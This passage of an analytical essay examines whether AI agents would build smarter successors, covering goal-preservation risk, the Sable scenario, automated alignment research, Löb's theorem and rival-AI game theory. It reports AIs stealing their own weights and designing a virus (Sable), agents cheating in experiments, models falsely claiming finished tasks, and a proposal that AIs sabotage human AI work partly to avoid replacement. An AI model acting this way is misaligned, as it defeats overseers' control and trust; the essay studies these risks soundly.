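| 4 | 94% | 66% | 62% |

Three generations are best. A fourth would be more capable, but the added risk of betrayal would outweigh what it could contribute. So the capped agent has reason to become smarter but to stop after the third generation, even if improvement takes no time or effort.

An uncapped agent can also stop if it dislikes risk enough. If it valued its results by their logarithm and a disloyal successor would leave it with nothing, it would refuse every gamble, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The gamble may also get safer with each generation, because a smarter successor might be better at aligning the next one, just as it is better at other research. If the chance of betrayal starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, the probability that the goals survive for ever is about 81 per cent. If instead each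 generation finds its successor harder to understand, the 35 per cent figure is too high.

### Improvements that need less trust

Salib's argument applies most clearly to an agent that trains a new network or retrains its own. An agent can also move to faster chips, add memory or run more copies of itself without changing its weights. If such a change doubles the agent's capability, it is worthwhile as long as the agent is more than 50 per cent sure that the result will still want what it wants, and it might reasonably be 99 per cent sure.

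Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but argues that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which would give people more opportunity to notice and intervene. He adds that great speed can change priorities by itself. A copy of a human mind running thousands of times as fast as the original would find the outside world almost motionless, and its goals might soon be very different from the original's. But an agent can rent faster chips without building a factory, and doubling its speed is a much smaller change than multiplying it by thousands.

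Salib argues that a large group of exact copies could behave in ways that none of them intended, as companies and governments often do. Copies could also become rivals if an agent's goal refers to the agent itself. If an agent wants to maximise the metal that it bends, its copy wants to maximise the metal that the copy bends. Salib expects such goals to be common because training normally rewards an AI for its own work. Copies would not conflict in this way if their goal were about the world, such as having the house clean by Friday. An agent could also limit how far a group drifts by giving each copy a short task and then deleting the copy, provided that the copies accepted deletion.

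Better scaffolds are also among the safer improvements, because they leave the underlying model unchanged. An agent that fears a disloyal successor can make all such improvements first, and has to decide whether to train a new model only when they run out. This weakens Salib's prediction of a plateau at human level, because an AI could go some way beyond that level before it reached an improvement it feared. How far depends on how soon the safer changes run out.

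Another objection is that some goals are easier to pass on than others. The goal of making paperclips can be described in one line, while even a very long description of human values would be incomplete. If simple goals survive the transfer better, the caution that Salib describes would restrain an AI with a simple, inhuman goal less than one that cares about people, even though the first is more dangerous.

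A goal that is simple to state may still be hard to instil, though. Opening chests is a simple goal, but training an agent to do it produced one that collected keys instead. Simplicity helps most if an agent can write its successor's goal directly into the code, as designers of chess programs do. No one can currently do that with a large neural network. And an AI that learned its goals in training may not have a simple goal itself, even if the formula used to train it was short.

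An agent may also misjudge p. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success without a successor and estimates p at 95 per cent, when the real figure is 50. If it builds the successor, its chance of success falls to less than 50 per cent. GPT-4 can explain the argument about AI risk, and Salib infers that later systems will understand it. But a system that understands a risk may not act on it. People who understand the argument keep building more capable AI, some because they think the risk is small and others because they expect to lose more by holding back.

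### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI in this position in their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which secretly steals a copy of its own weights and gets hold of 2,000 processors to run on. Sable then tries to improve itself and finds that it faces the alignment problem too. Further training would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while preserving them, so it puts off the attempt.

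Sable still gains power in other ways. When Galvanic is about to release a smaller model called Sable-mini, Sable breaks in and replaces that model's weights with ones it has chosen. It earns and steals money, recruits people and acquires robots. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable also experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field and "lobotomized so as to follow orders". Sable uses one that specialises in biomedicine to design a virus that devastates humanity. Sable comes to understand its own workings completely three years after it left the laboratory. It writes a more intelligent version of itself, with the same memories and preferences, only after reaching that understanding, and then starts on the rapid series of improvements that Good described.

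Sable's abilities appear in Salib's third order, which he rates as low in danger, yet the story ends in human extinction. Salib expects people to use the pause to solve alignment, but Sable uses it to gain control of the world. Sable also avoids the loss of control that concerns Gans by giving specialist work to narrow helpers and keeping each one too limited outside its field to rebel.

According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose AIs that can't improve themselves much until late in the story. They expect a catastrophe even if AI progress is fairly slow. The story's details are easy to change. In a video version by AI in Context, for example, Sable fine-tunes its own weights, partly because that is simpler to tell and closer to how present systems work. A story can't show how likely any of this is, but this plot has no obvious contradiction, which is enough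 to show that an AI's refusal to improve itself wouldn't make it safe for people.

### AI systems that align other AI systems

Salib wrote that no AI had solved alignment, and none has since. But AI systems have begun to do some of the research, which provides evidence of how well they can shape another system's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour on one processor and score the result on three to five tests. It could then build on its own methods or those of the other agents.

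For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test, which the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead is probably luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

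This counts against the view that alignment is beyond present AI. It is weaker evidence that an agent could align a smarter successor, because most of the models in the experiment were far weaker than the agents that trained them. In a smaller trial closer to that case, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents in the main experiment. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults. The researchers note that this result covers only those faults, not alignment in general.

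People had also chosen the faults the agents were correcting and built the tests they used. An AI that wanted to pass on its own goals would first have to find out what they were and then devise tests for them. The rules barred agents from using their own behaviour as training data, which is the obvious method for an AI that wants a successor like itself. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so an AI with only one way of checking its successor's goals should be wary of a good score.

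Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and found cheating in about 38 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded those runs, but they could exclude only the cheating they detected. An agent that delegated the alignment of its successor to other AIs would have to watch for the same behaviour. The experiment measures how well AI systems align a model when told to. It doesn't test what an AI system would do if it could quietly give the next model its own goals, or whether it would refuse to help build a successor it distrusted.

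Some developers nevertheless hope to make powerful AI safe through a chain of such steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of agents works with human researchers to figure out how to align the next generation and to estimate whether it is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is reassuring, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. They hope each step is small enough for the current agents to manage.

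Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming and everyone is trying to make it work. Much alignment research consists of judgements that people can't reliably check, such as how far good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in a situation too dangerous to test. Training rewards agents for research that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research the experiment that exposes one might be the release of a dangerous system.

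Current models already make errors of this kind on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can still catch most of these errors fairly easily. The argument is a warning about what could go wrong with later systems whose work is harder to check, and it includes no estimate of how often that would happen.

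Bowkis and colleagues write about people who rely on AI research, but much of their argument also applies to an AI that checks its own successor. Such an AI can't safely test what a more powerful system would do with real power. It can run a thousand copies of itself as reviewers, but they share its training and probably its blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues stress the danger of shared blind spots because pieces of evidence that seem to support one another may all depend on the same mistake.

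Suppose an agent initially thinks its successor is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, and gives it three tests. A loyal successor always passes, and a disloyal one has a 10 per cent chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a disloyal successor has a one in a thousand chance of passing all three, so a perfect record raises the agent's confidence that the successor is loyal from 50 to 99.9 per cent. If the tests share a flaw, so that a disloyal successor that passes one passes them all, the same record raises that confidence only to 91 per cent.

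An uncapped agent that expects a tenfold gain would build the successor without any tests, so its choice doesn't depend on whether the tests are independent or share a blind spot. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of reaching its goal should build the successor if the tests are independent and refuse if they aren't. More tests with the same blind spot won't help it decide. It would need another kind of evidence, such as a proof that the successor is safe, or it could do the job itself.

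## Whether an agent can prove that a smarter successor is safe to build

Unlike testing, a valid proof covers every case, including those too dangerous to try. But an agent can't prove that a smarter successor is safe by checking each of the successor's future actions. If the agent could work out all those actions, it could take them itself and wouldn't need the successor.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were in this position. They didn't know which moves it would play, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it would play to win. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, names this kind of reasoning after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a mind, often one much like your own, whose exact outputs you can't predict.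 A chess player who decides to think for another minute reasons the same way. She can't know what she will think, but she expects her thoughts to be aimed at winning.

The builder therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor, based on some fact about how it chooses that holds whatever it chooses. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the search for such a reason as part of making sure an intelligence explosion serves human interests.

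### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors on its own pattern, like repeated tiles on a floor. Their agents take an action only after proving it is safe.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent of this type. It has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests other actions, and it has to supply a proof with each one that

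expected utility of the suggestion ≥ expected utility of the default

The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default action. As long as everything it can prove is true, it never does worse than the default, however bad the suggestions are. Fallenstein and Soares admit that real agents won't use logic for all their reasoning. They chose proof because it suits reasoning about source code, and because they expect a self-improving AI to use it when it needs very high confidence in the code of its next version.

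Now suppose the agent is considering a successor of the same design with a much better source of suggestions. The case for building it is short:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default action.

If the successor's default is no worse than the agent's own, the agent can go ahead. It can confirm how the successor chooses by reading the code, without predicting any of its actions. But the agent can't prove that whatever the successor proves is true, even if the successor uses the same axioms and rules of proof.

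### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "the axioms prove P". Trusting the axioms about P means accepting that

□P → P

or, in words, that if the axioms prove P, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this only when it can already prove P itself.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If our axioms could prove the modest statement "if these axioms prove the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true," then by Löb's theorem they would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false.

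The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Suppose the system can prove □P → P.

1. If L has a proof, the system can prove what L claims, which is that a proof of L implies P. It can also confirm that L has a proof. Together these give a proof of P, so □L → □P.
2. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
3. That is exactly what L claims, so the system has now proved L.
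4. A proof of L implies P, so the system has proved P.

These steps work for any P, so a system that trusted all of its own proofs could prove anything, including 0 = 1. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent could prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, so it would approve any action.

The same limit affects simpler kinds of delegation. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it from the machine's own axioms. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine needs before it can act. Although the machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly and that the proof will pass a check, it can't act until it has checked every line itself.

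An obvious repair is to let the machine act on "the axioms prove P" as well as on P. This solves the assistant's problem but not some similar ones. For example, the machine might prove that for each day n, its axioms prove a plan safe on day n, but still be unable to conclude that the plan is safe on every day. Weaver's solution adds the notion that a statement is "assertible", meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. In exchange, it has no general rule that assertible statements are true, and it doesn't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged system never declares a false statement of arithmetic assertible. A designer could therefore let an agent act on arithmetic statements the system declares assertible, but would be relying on a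 guarantee proved from outside the system.

An agent that looks only for short proofs has the same difficulty. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length, provided that length is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a bounded version still holds under weaker assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs.

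### Counting down through weaker systems

An agent can trust the proofs of a system of axioms weaker than its own. Let T0 be the standard axioms of mathematics. Let T1 be T0 with the added rule that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same rule about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T3 can approve a successor that reasons in T2. The table shows such a chain, assuming that each generation is twice as capable as the last.

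| Generation | Capability | Reasons in | Can vouch for proofs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | T3 | T2, T1, T0 |
| 2 | 2 | T2 | T1, T0 |
| 3 | 4 | T1 | T0 |
| 4 | 8 | T0 | none of these |

The fourth agent has no successor that it can approve in this way. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts in T7 and can rewrite itself only seven times, which they find unsatisfactory. Starting at a higher level only delays the last rewrite. Even an agent that starts at an infinite level has to choose a lower one for its successor, and every such descending sequence ends after finitely many generations.

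A long countdown is enough for many limited agents. An agent with a ten-year deadline and permission to produce one new version a quarter needs only 40 levels. It needs more if it also has to justify leaving itself unchanged, as in Fallenstein and Soares's model. At one decision a second, it would use about 32 million levels a year. But a large number takes little space to write down, so an agent with a finite job could still start with enough levels.

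Another drawback of the countdown is that each generation can prove less than its builder. A standard example from logic is the hydra game, where a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones. The usual axioms of arithmetic can prove that the player beats a monster of any particular height, but not that the player always wins. The general result becomes provable after adding the rule that whatever those axioms prove is true. A successor could therefore be far faster than its builder and still be unable to prove a theorem that its builder could. This would seldom matter in practice if the lowest system contained all of standard mathematics.

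### The button that nobody presses

Suppose that logic did allow an agent to trust its own future proofs. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice the next day with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Either way the goal would be met, so it waits. It reasons the same way every later day, so nobody ever presses the button.

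This is the procrastination paradox. The button agent gains nothing by waiting and only believes that waiting does no harm, unlike the agent that postpones its work forever because each delay brings a gain.

An agent that reasons with standard axioms presses the button at once, because it can't prove that its future proofs are true and so can't justify waiting. Löb's theorem therefore keeps it from accepting a bad argument for delay. Any method that gives agents more trust in their successors has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

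Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to let a chain of agents continue forever. In one of their constructions, each agent can trust the next but not itself, and every agent also believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction. This defect turned out to be hard to avoid. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem that if each theory in an endless series proves that everything the next one proves is true, then the theories can describe only "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. Such a theory can be free of contradictions and still prove that somebody will press the button on some day, although nobody presses it on day 1, day 2 or any other day one could count to.

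Another construction replaces full trust with an unknown number, k. If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its builder may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, as long as k is above zero. A mathematician looking from outside can see that k may be as large as one likes, but it is hard to say what a real agent would mean by a belief about k.

### Deadlines, discounting and the risk of failure

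The paradox disappears if the chain has a last member. If the button has to be pressed by day ten, the agent on day ten can't leave the job to anyone, so it presses. All the earlier agents can prove this, so their trust is justified. But they may still leave the button until the last day, when a single breakdown would ruin the plan.

Discounting also removes the paradox. If pressing the button on day t is worth 0.99^t, pressing it today is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent can't prove that waiting is just as good.

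Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting to justify an endless series of rewrites. If later results count for less each year, the distant future can change the total only slightly. At a discount of 10 per cent a year, everything after the first 50 years makes up about 0.5 per cent of the greatest possible total. A claim about the whole future then breaks up into claims about longer and longer finite periods, each of which a computer could check if the agent's model of the world is computable. There is an endless series of true theories in which each can prove that the next is right about claims of this type. The theorem about nonstandard numbers doesn't rule this out, because the trust is limited to claims like "the AI has not destroyed the world by year t", for every t, and doesn't extend to claims like "somebody will press the button eventually".

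Discounting works only if the agent really cares less about later results. Even at a discount of 1 per cent a year, a disaster a thousand years from now counts about 23,000 times less than the same disaster today. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad can't adopt the discount just because it makes the proofs work.

A chance that the successor will fail has a similar effect. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance each day of breaking down before it can press the button, waiting one day leaves at most a 99 per cent chance of success. Pressing now is certain to succeed, so the agent presses now. But the same risk also counts against useful successors. An agent that allows for a 1 per cent chance of failure in every replacement can't prove that a successor with no other advantage is as good as itself.

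### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, predates this debate by a decade. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, its surroundings and its goal. Part of the program searches for proofs, and it makes a rewrite when it has proved that

utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search

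When the machine evaluates the option of continuing to search, it counts every better rewrite it might find later, so it doesn't take the first small improvement if it can expect to do better by waiting. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite the machine makes is the best choice in this sense, if its axioms are consistent.

We can assume the proviso from outside, but the machine can't prove it. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and to show that they are, the machine must trust the searcher's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares note that their own agent essentially becomes a Gödel machine if it keeps choosing by proof by default, and that it then becomes very difficult to prove that any rewrite is worthwhile.

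Requiring a strict improvement protects the machine from the button paradox, because waiting is never better than pressing. It also rules out changes that are merely harmless. Schmidhuber's relaxed version accepts any change that doesn't make things worse, and the button agent uses this weaker standard.

### Probability instead of certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. The procrastination paradox can still arise in such reasoning. Paul Christiano and others designed a logic in which an agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, and Fallenstein and Soares report that this logic allows the paradox in almost the same form. Each agent can be certain that somebody will press the button later because it is certain that the next agent is certain of it, and these beliefs are consistent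 with one another even though nobody presses the button.

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several logics that economists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief also become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would be content to leave its later decisions to itself. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In their example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss,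 a commitment to pay is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

An ordinary agent keeps its $10 if it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. They assume the world is fair, meaning that the agent's reward depends on what it does, not on how it decides. The agent then never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could achieve the same result by planning from the start to act as its rewritten self would. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles all of the agent's actions, so it never has to decide whether to trust a later self.

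An agent that makes one decision at a time can end up with a worse result than it could have had. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its other choice is green, it will choose red. It would then do better to rewrite itself to always choose green.

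In their main theorem, such an agent again never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, but Demski and colleagues need five assumptions:

- Each rewrite changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't trigger further rewrites.
- An action has the same result whether the agent chooses it or an earlier rewrite forces it.
- The agent expects no coordination traps like the one with the buttons.
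- The agent knows the rule by which it will choose later, though not what it will choose.
- It expects that rule to do at least as well as the best action it could name in advance.

The proof compares forcing a later action with leaving the choice open. A forced action can't be better than the best one available, and the agent expects its later self to do as well as the best, so the agent gains nothing by forcing one.

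The results depend heavily on the last assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they admit that it comes close to breaking Vinge's rule. The agent must also be able to calculate what it expects itself to expect, and the known methods for doing that consistently are too slow for any computer. The researchers call their results sketches and hope to extend them to agents that are unsure about calculations they haven't yet done.

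The theorem also leaves out the reason for building a smarter successor. Its agent already picks the best action by its own estimates, so a rewrite can't make it better at choosing. The theorem explains why such an agent would keep its way of deciding, but not when a weaker agent should hand its decisions to a stronger one.

### Evidence, testing and small errors

Most agents act without proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept changes because they did well in tests, and people rely on their own future judgement without proving it sound. An agent that applies the trust thresholds worked out earlier doesn't need certainty, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from building a successor.

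The usual reply is that small errors add up over a long series of successors. The next table shows the chance that every handover preserves the agent's goals, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

| Chance of error per generation | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

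An agent that expects a thousand generations needs an error rate so low that ordinary testing could hardly confirm it. Observing 1,000 successful handovers, for example, wouldn't distinguish well between rates of 0.1 per cent and 0.001 per cent. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't fully learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it has never seen all the consequences. The reply has much less force for an agent that needs only five generations to finish its job, since an error rate of 0.1 per cent per generation gives a total risk of about 0.5 per cent.

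Proof wouldn't eliminate the risk either. A Gödel machine reasons from axioms about its hardware and surroundings, and if one of them is false, the machine can approve a harmful change on the basis of a valid proof. A safety proof also needs a formal definition of "safe". Nobody can yet write one for a large neural network, so an AI trying to prove such a successor safe would fail long before Löb's theorem became an obstacle.

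Löb's theorem would hold back an agent that insisted on proof, wanted an endless line of successors with its own axioms, and cared equally about every future date. An agent whose task has a fixed limit can give each successor a weaker formal system than the last, and an agent that discounts the future can approve successors indefinitely. Current AI systems don't decide by proof, so the theorem gives them almost no reason to stay as they are.

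An agent that insists on proof can also keep the final decision and use the smarter system as an adviser. The agent checks each proof line by line, as Weaver's machine does, so it never has to assume that the adviser's proofs are correct. This works well when checking a proof is much quicker than finding it. But the agent can act only as fast as it can check, and some proofs would be too long for it to read.

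## Rivals and improvement that no one would choose alone

An agent that works alone loses only time by checking an adviser's proofs line by line. If it has a rival for the same customers or metal, a rival that doesn't check may take them all before the careful agent finishes.

Like an earlier deadline, a rival leaves an agent less time it can count on, and so less reason to improve before acting. But a rival also makes relative ability matter. An agent that needs six years of improvement before it can solve a problem has no reason to begin if a rival will solve it in five. If the rival will take seven, the agent has to begin within a year to solve it first.

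Competition can also make agents pay for improvements that leave none of them better off. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 1, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends on improvement. An agent that spends x against a rival's y ends up with

x / (x + y) − x

If the rival spends only 0.01, the agent can spend 0.09 and take 90 per cent of the prize, so neither can safely spend so little. The race settles when each spends 0.25. Each then gets half the prize, as it would have if both had spent 0.01, but together they have spent half of the prize's value. An agent with no rival would spend almost nothing and get the whole prize.

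### Conitzer's game

That calculation leaves out any harm a smarter successor might do. Conitzer includes that harm in a game he wrote down after an October 2026 meeting held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Some people there described the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both go ahead than if neither does. Others disagreed with that description.

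In Conitzer's game, each of two players either builds or refrains. Building is worth 1 to the builder and nothing to the other player, and it does expected damage d to each player. If both build and the damages add up, each suffers 2d. The table shows one player's payoff.

| | The other builds | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
| Refrain | −d | 0 |

Building changes a player's own payoff by 1 − d whatever the other player does, so it is the better choice as long as d is below 1. But if both build, each gets 1 − 2d, which is negative when d is above 1/2. When d is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each builder counts the damage to itself and ignores the equal damage to the other.

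Adding players widens the range of d that produces this dilemma. With n players whose damages all add up, each still does better by building when d is below 1, but if they all build, they all lose when d is above 1/n. With ten players, the dilemma occurs when d is between 0.1 and 1.

### When the damage doesn't add up

Two projects may be no more dangerous than one, since it could be that either every such process ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which. Conitzer therefore considers the opposite extreme, in which both players suffer d whether one of them builds or both do. A player who expects the other to build then gets 1 − d by building and −d by refraining, so building is better by 1 whatever the value of d. A player who expects the other to refrain should build only if d is below 1.

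| Do damages add up? | d | Each player's payoff if both build | Payoffs if only one builds (builder, other) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | both build and gain |
| yes | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | both build and lose |
| yes | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | neither builds |
| no | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4, −1/4 | both build and gain |
| no | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4, −3/4 | both build and gain |
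| no | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 | neither builds, or both do and lose |

The last row is a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each is tempted to settle for a hare in case the other does. Refraining from building corresponds to hunting the stag. Whether both players refrain or both build, neither has a reason to switch alone.

Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, either neighbour's candles will burn all of it down, so if one lights candles, the other might as well do the same. He finds it odd that they would end up here when not lighting candles is the natural starting point. His best explanation is that the neighbours are used to lighting tiny candles, which did no harm, and the shops now sell only large ones. AI developers are similarly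 used to everyone going ahead with less ambitious systems.

How sure must a player be that the other will refrain? If the chance is x, refraining costs an expected d × (1 − x), while building yields 1 − d for certain. Refraining is better when

x > 1/d

At d = 3/2, a player needs to be more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At d = 10, it needs to be only 10 per cent sure, so rivals who believe the danger is great can hold back even if they trust each other little. According to Conitzer, most people at the meeting would have put d well above 3/2.

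Promises are also more credible in a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma with d = 3/4, a player who builds gets 1/4 if the other refrains and −1/2 if both build, so a player who intends to build has a reason to falsely promise restraint. In the flammable house, a player who builds gets −1/2 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by deceiving the other.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for d between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt for d between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither player should build, whatever the other does. These boundaries also depend on his assumption that a rival's success is worth nothing to the player who refrains. If it instead lowers that player's payoff by 0.5, for instance through lost customers, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma for d between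 1/2 and 1 even when the second project adds no damage.

Other writers disagree in much the same way about which game the rivals are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that countries racing to superintelligence face a trust dilemma. On that view, the race raises the risk of war and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound choice. In Conitzer's terms, these writers disagree about whether d is above or below 1, and nobody has measured d.

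### When the players are AIs

An AI that builds a successor also risks the successor turning against it, and d should include that risk. Conitzer measures damage in units of the builder's benefit, so d is high for an agent whose capped goal is nearly complete, because it has little left to gain. Suppose a loyal successor would raise an agent's chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, but one successor in five would be disloyal and make the agent fail. The benefit is 9 percentage points and the expected damage is about 20, so d is 2.2. This agent would refrain from building if it were alone. If a rival runs the same risk, and a second disloyal successor would add no further damage, the agent will refrain only if it is more than 45 per cent sure that the rival will refrain too.

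A rival's successor may also take the agent's resources deliberately. Suppose this would cut the agent's chance of success from 90 to 40 per cent unless the agent had its own successor to protect it. The trust it needs to justify building that successor falls from 91 to 40 per cent, because it has much less to lose. If the successor could raise its chance only from 40 to 44 per cent, it would again need 91 per cent trust. Competition therefore pushes a cautious agent to build a successor only when that successor would help protect it from the rival.

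Salib accepts that an arms race could make AIs improve themselves even if each would rather not, but he thinks they could refuse together more easily than people can. They might show each other their code to verify what the other will do. An AI might also be able to predict a rival that is an exact copy of itself. And there may be very few AIs that need to coordinate, since the first one able to improve itself will have no others to coordinate with.

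Agents that can read each other's code can commit to refraining in a way that a promise doesn't allow. A simple program could refrain if the other program's text is identical to its own and build otherwise. Two copies of it would both refrain, but a difference of one comma would make both build. Critch's work on Löb's theorem provides a sturdier rule, which is to refrain if one can prove that the other refrains, and otherwise build. Two agents that follow this rule will both refrain rather than wait for each other forever. If a proof existed that both refrain, each would find it and refrain. The agents can therefore prove that if "both refrain" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from trusting all its own proofs, then lets them prove that both refrain. A rival that builds can't exploit the rule as long as the axioms are sound, because no valid proof will show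 that it refrains.

Today's models can't use this method, because nobody can read a large neural network well enough to prove what it will do. Salib notes that the other AI would have to be able to understand the relevant code. Each AI would also need evidence that the code it sees is the code the other runs, and that the other's owner has no other system elsewhere.

Copies can both refrain from building without reading each other, but only if each treats the other's choice as the same as its own. If d = 3/4 and damages add up, such an agent compares −1/2 if both build with 0 if neither does, so it refrains. An agent that treats its copy's choice as already fixed will build, and so will the copy. Models from different companies aren't copies, so this argument for refraining doesn't directly apply to them.

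Salib thinks collective refusal could also fail because people would keep making capable AIs until some of those AIs broke the agreement. He suggests that the AIs might therefore stop people from making more, by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The AIs would also have a selfish motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Such sabotage might prevent a dangerous successor, but only if the AIs could already override the people in charge of them.

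The forum essay *On the Adolescence of Technology* predicts that a data centre full of AIs as able as geniuses would immediately begin full recursive self-improvement. A reader replied that AIs clearly smarter than people would see the danger and, unless they solved alignment at once, would ban or pause full self-improvement until later. The reader still expected these AIs to overtake people in the strategically important abilities that don't carry this risk, in which case the ban would protect the AIs more than it protected people.

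### If 99 agents refrain, the hundredth builds

Suppose 99 agents out of 100 decline to build a smarter successor because it probably wouldn't share their goals. The hundredth builds one anyway, because it doesn't care about that risk or wrongly thinks its successor will be loyal. Whether a successor appears then depends on the least cautious agent, so knowing what most agents would do is little help in predicting the outcome.

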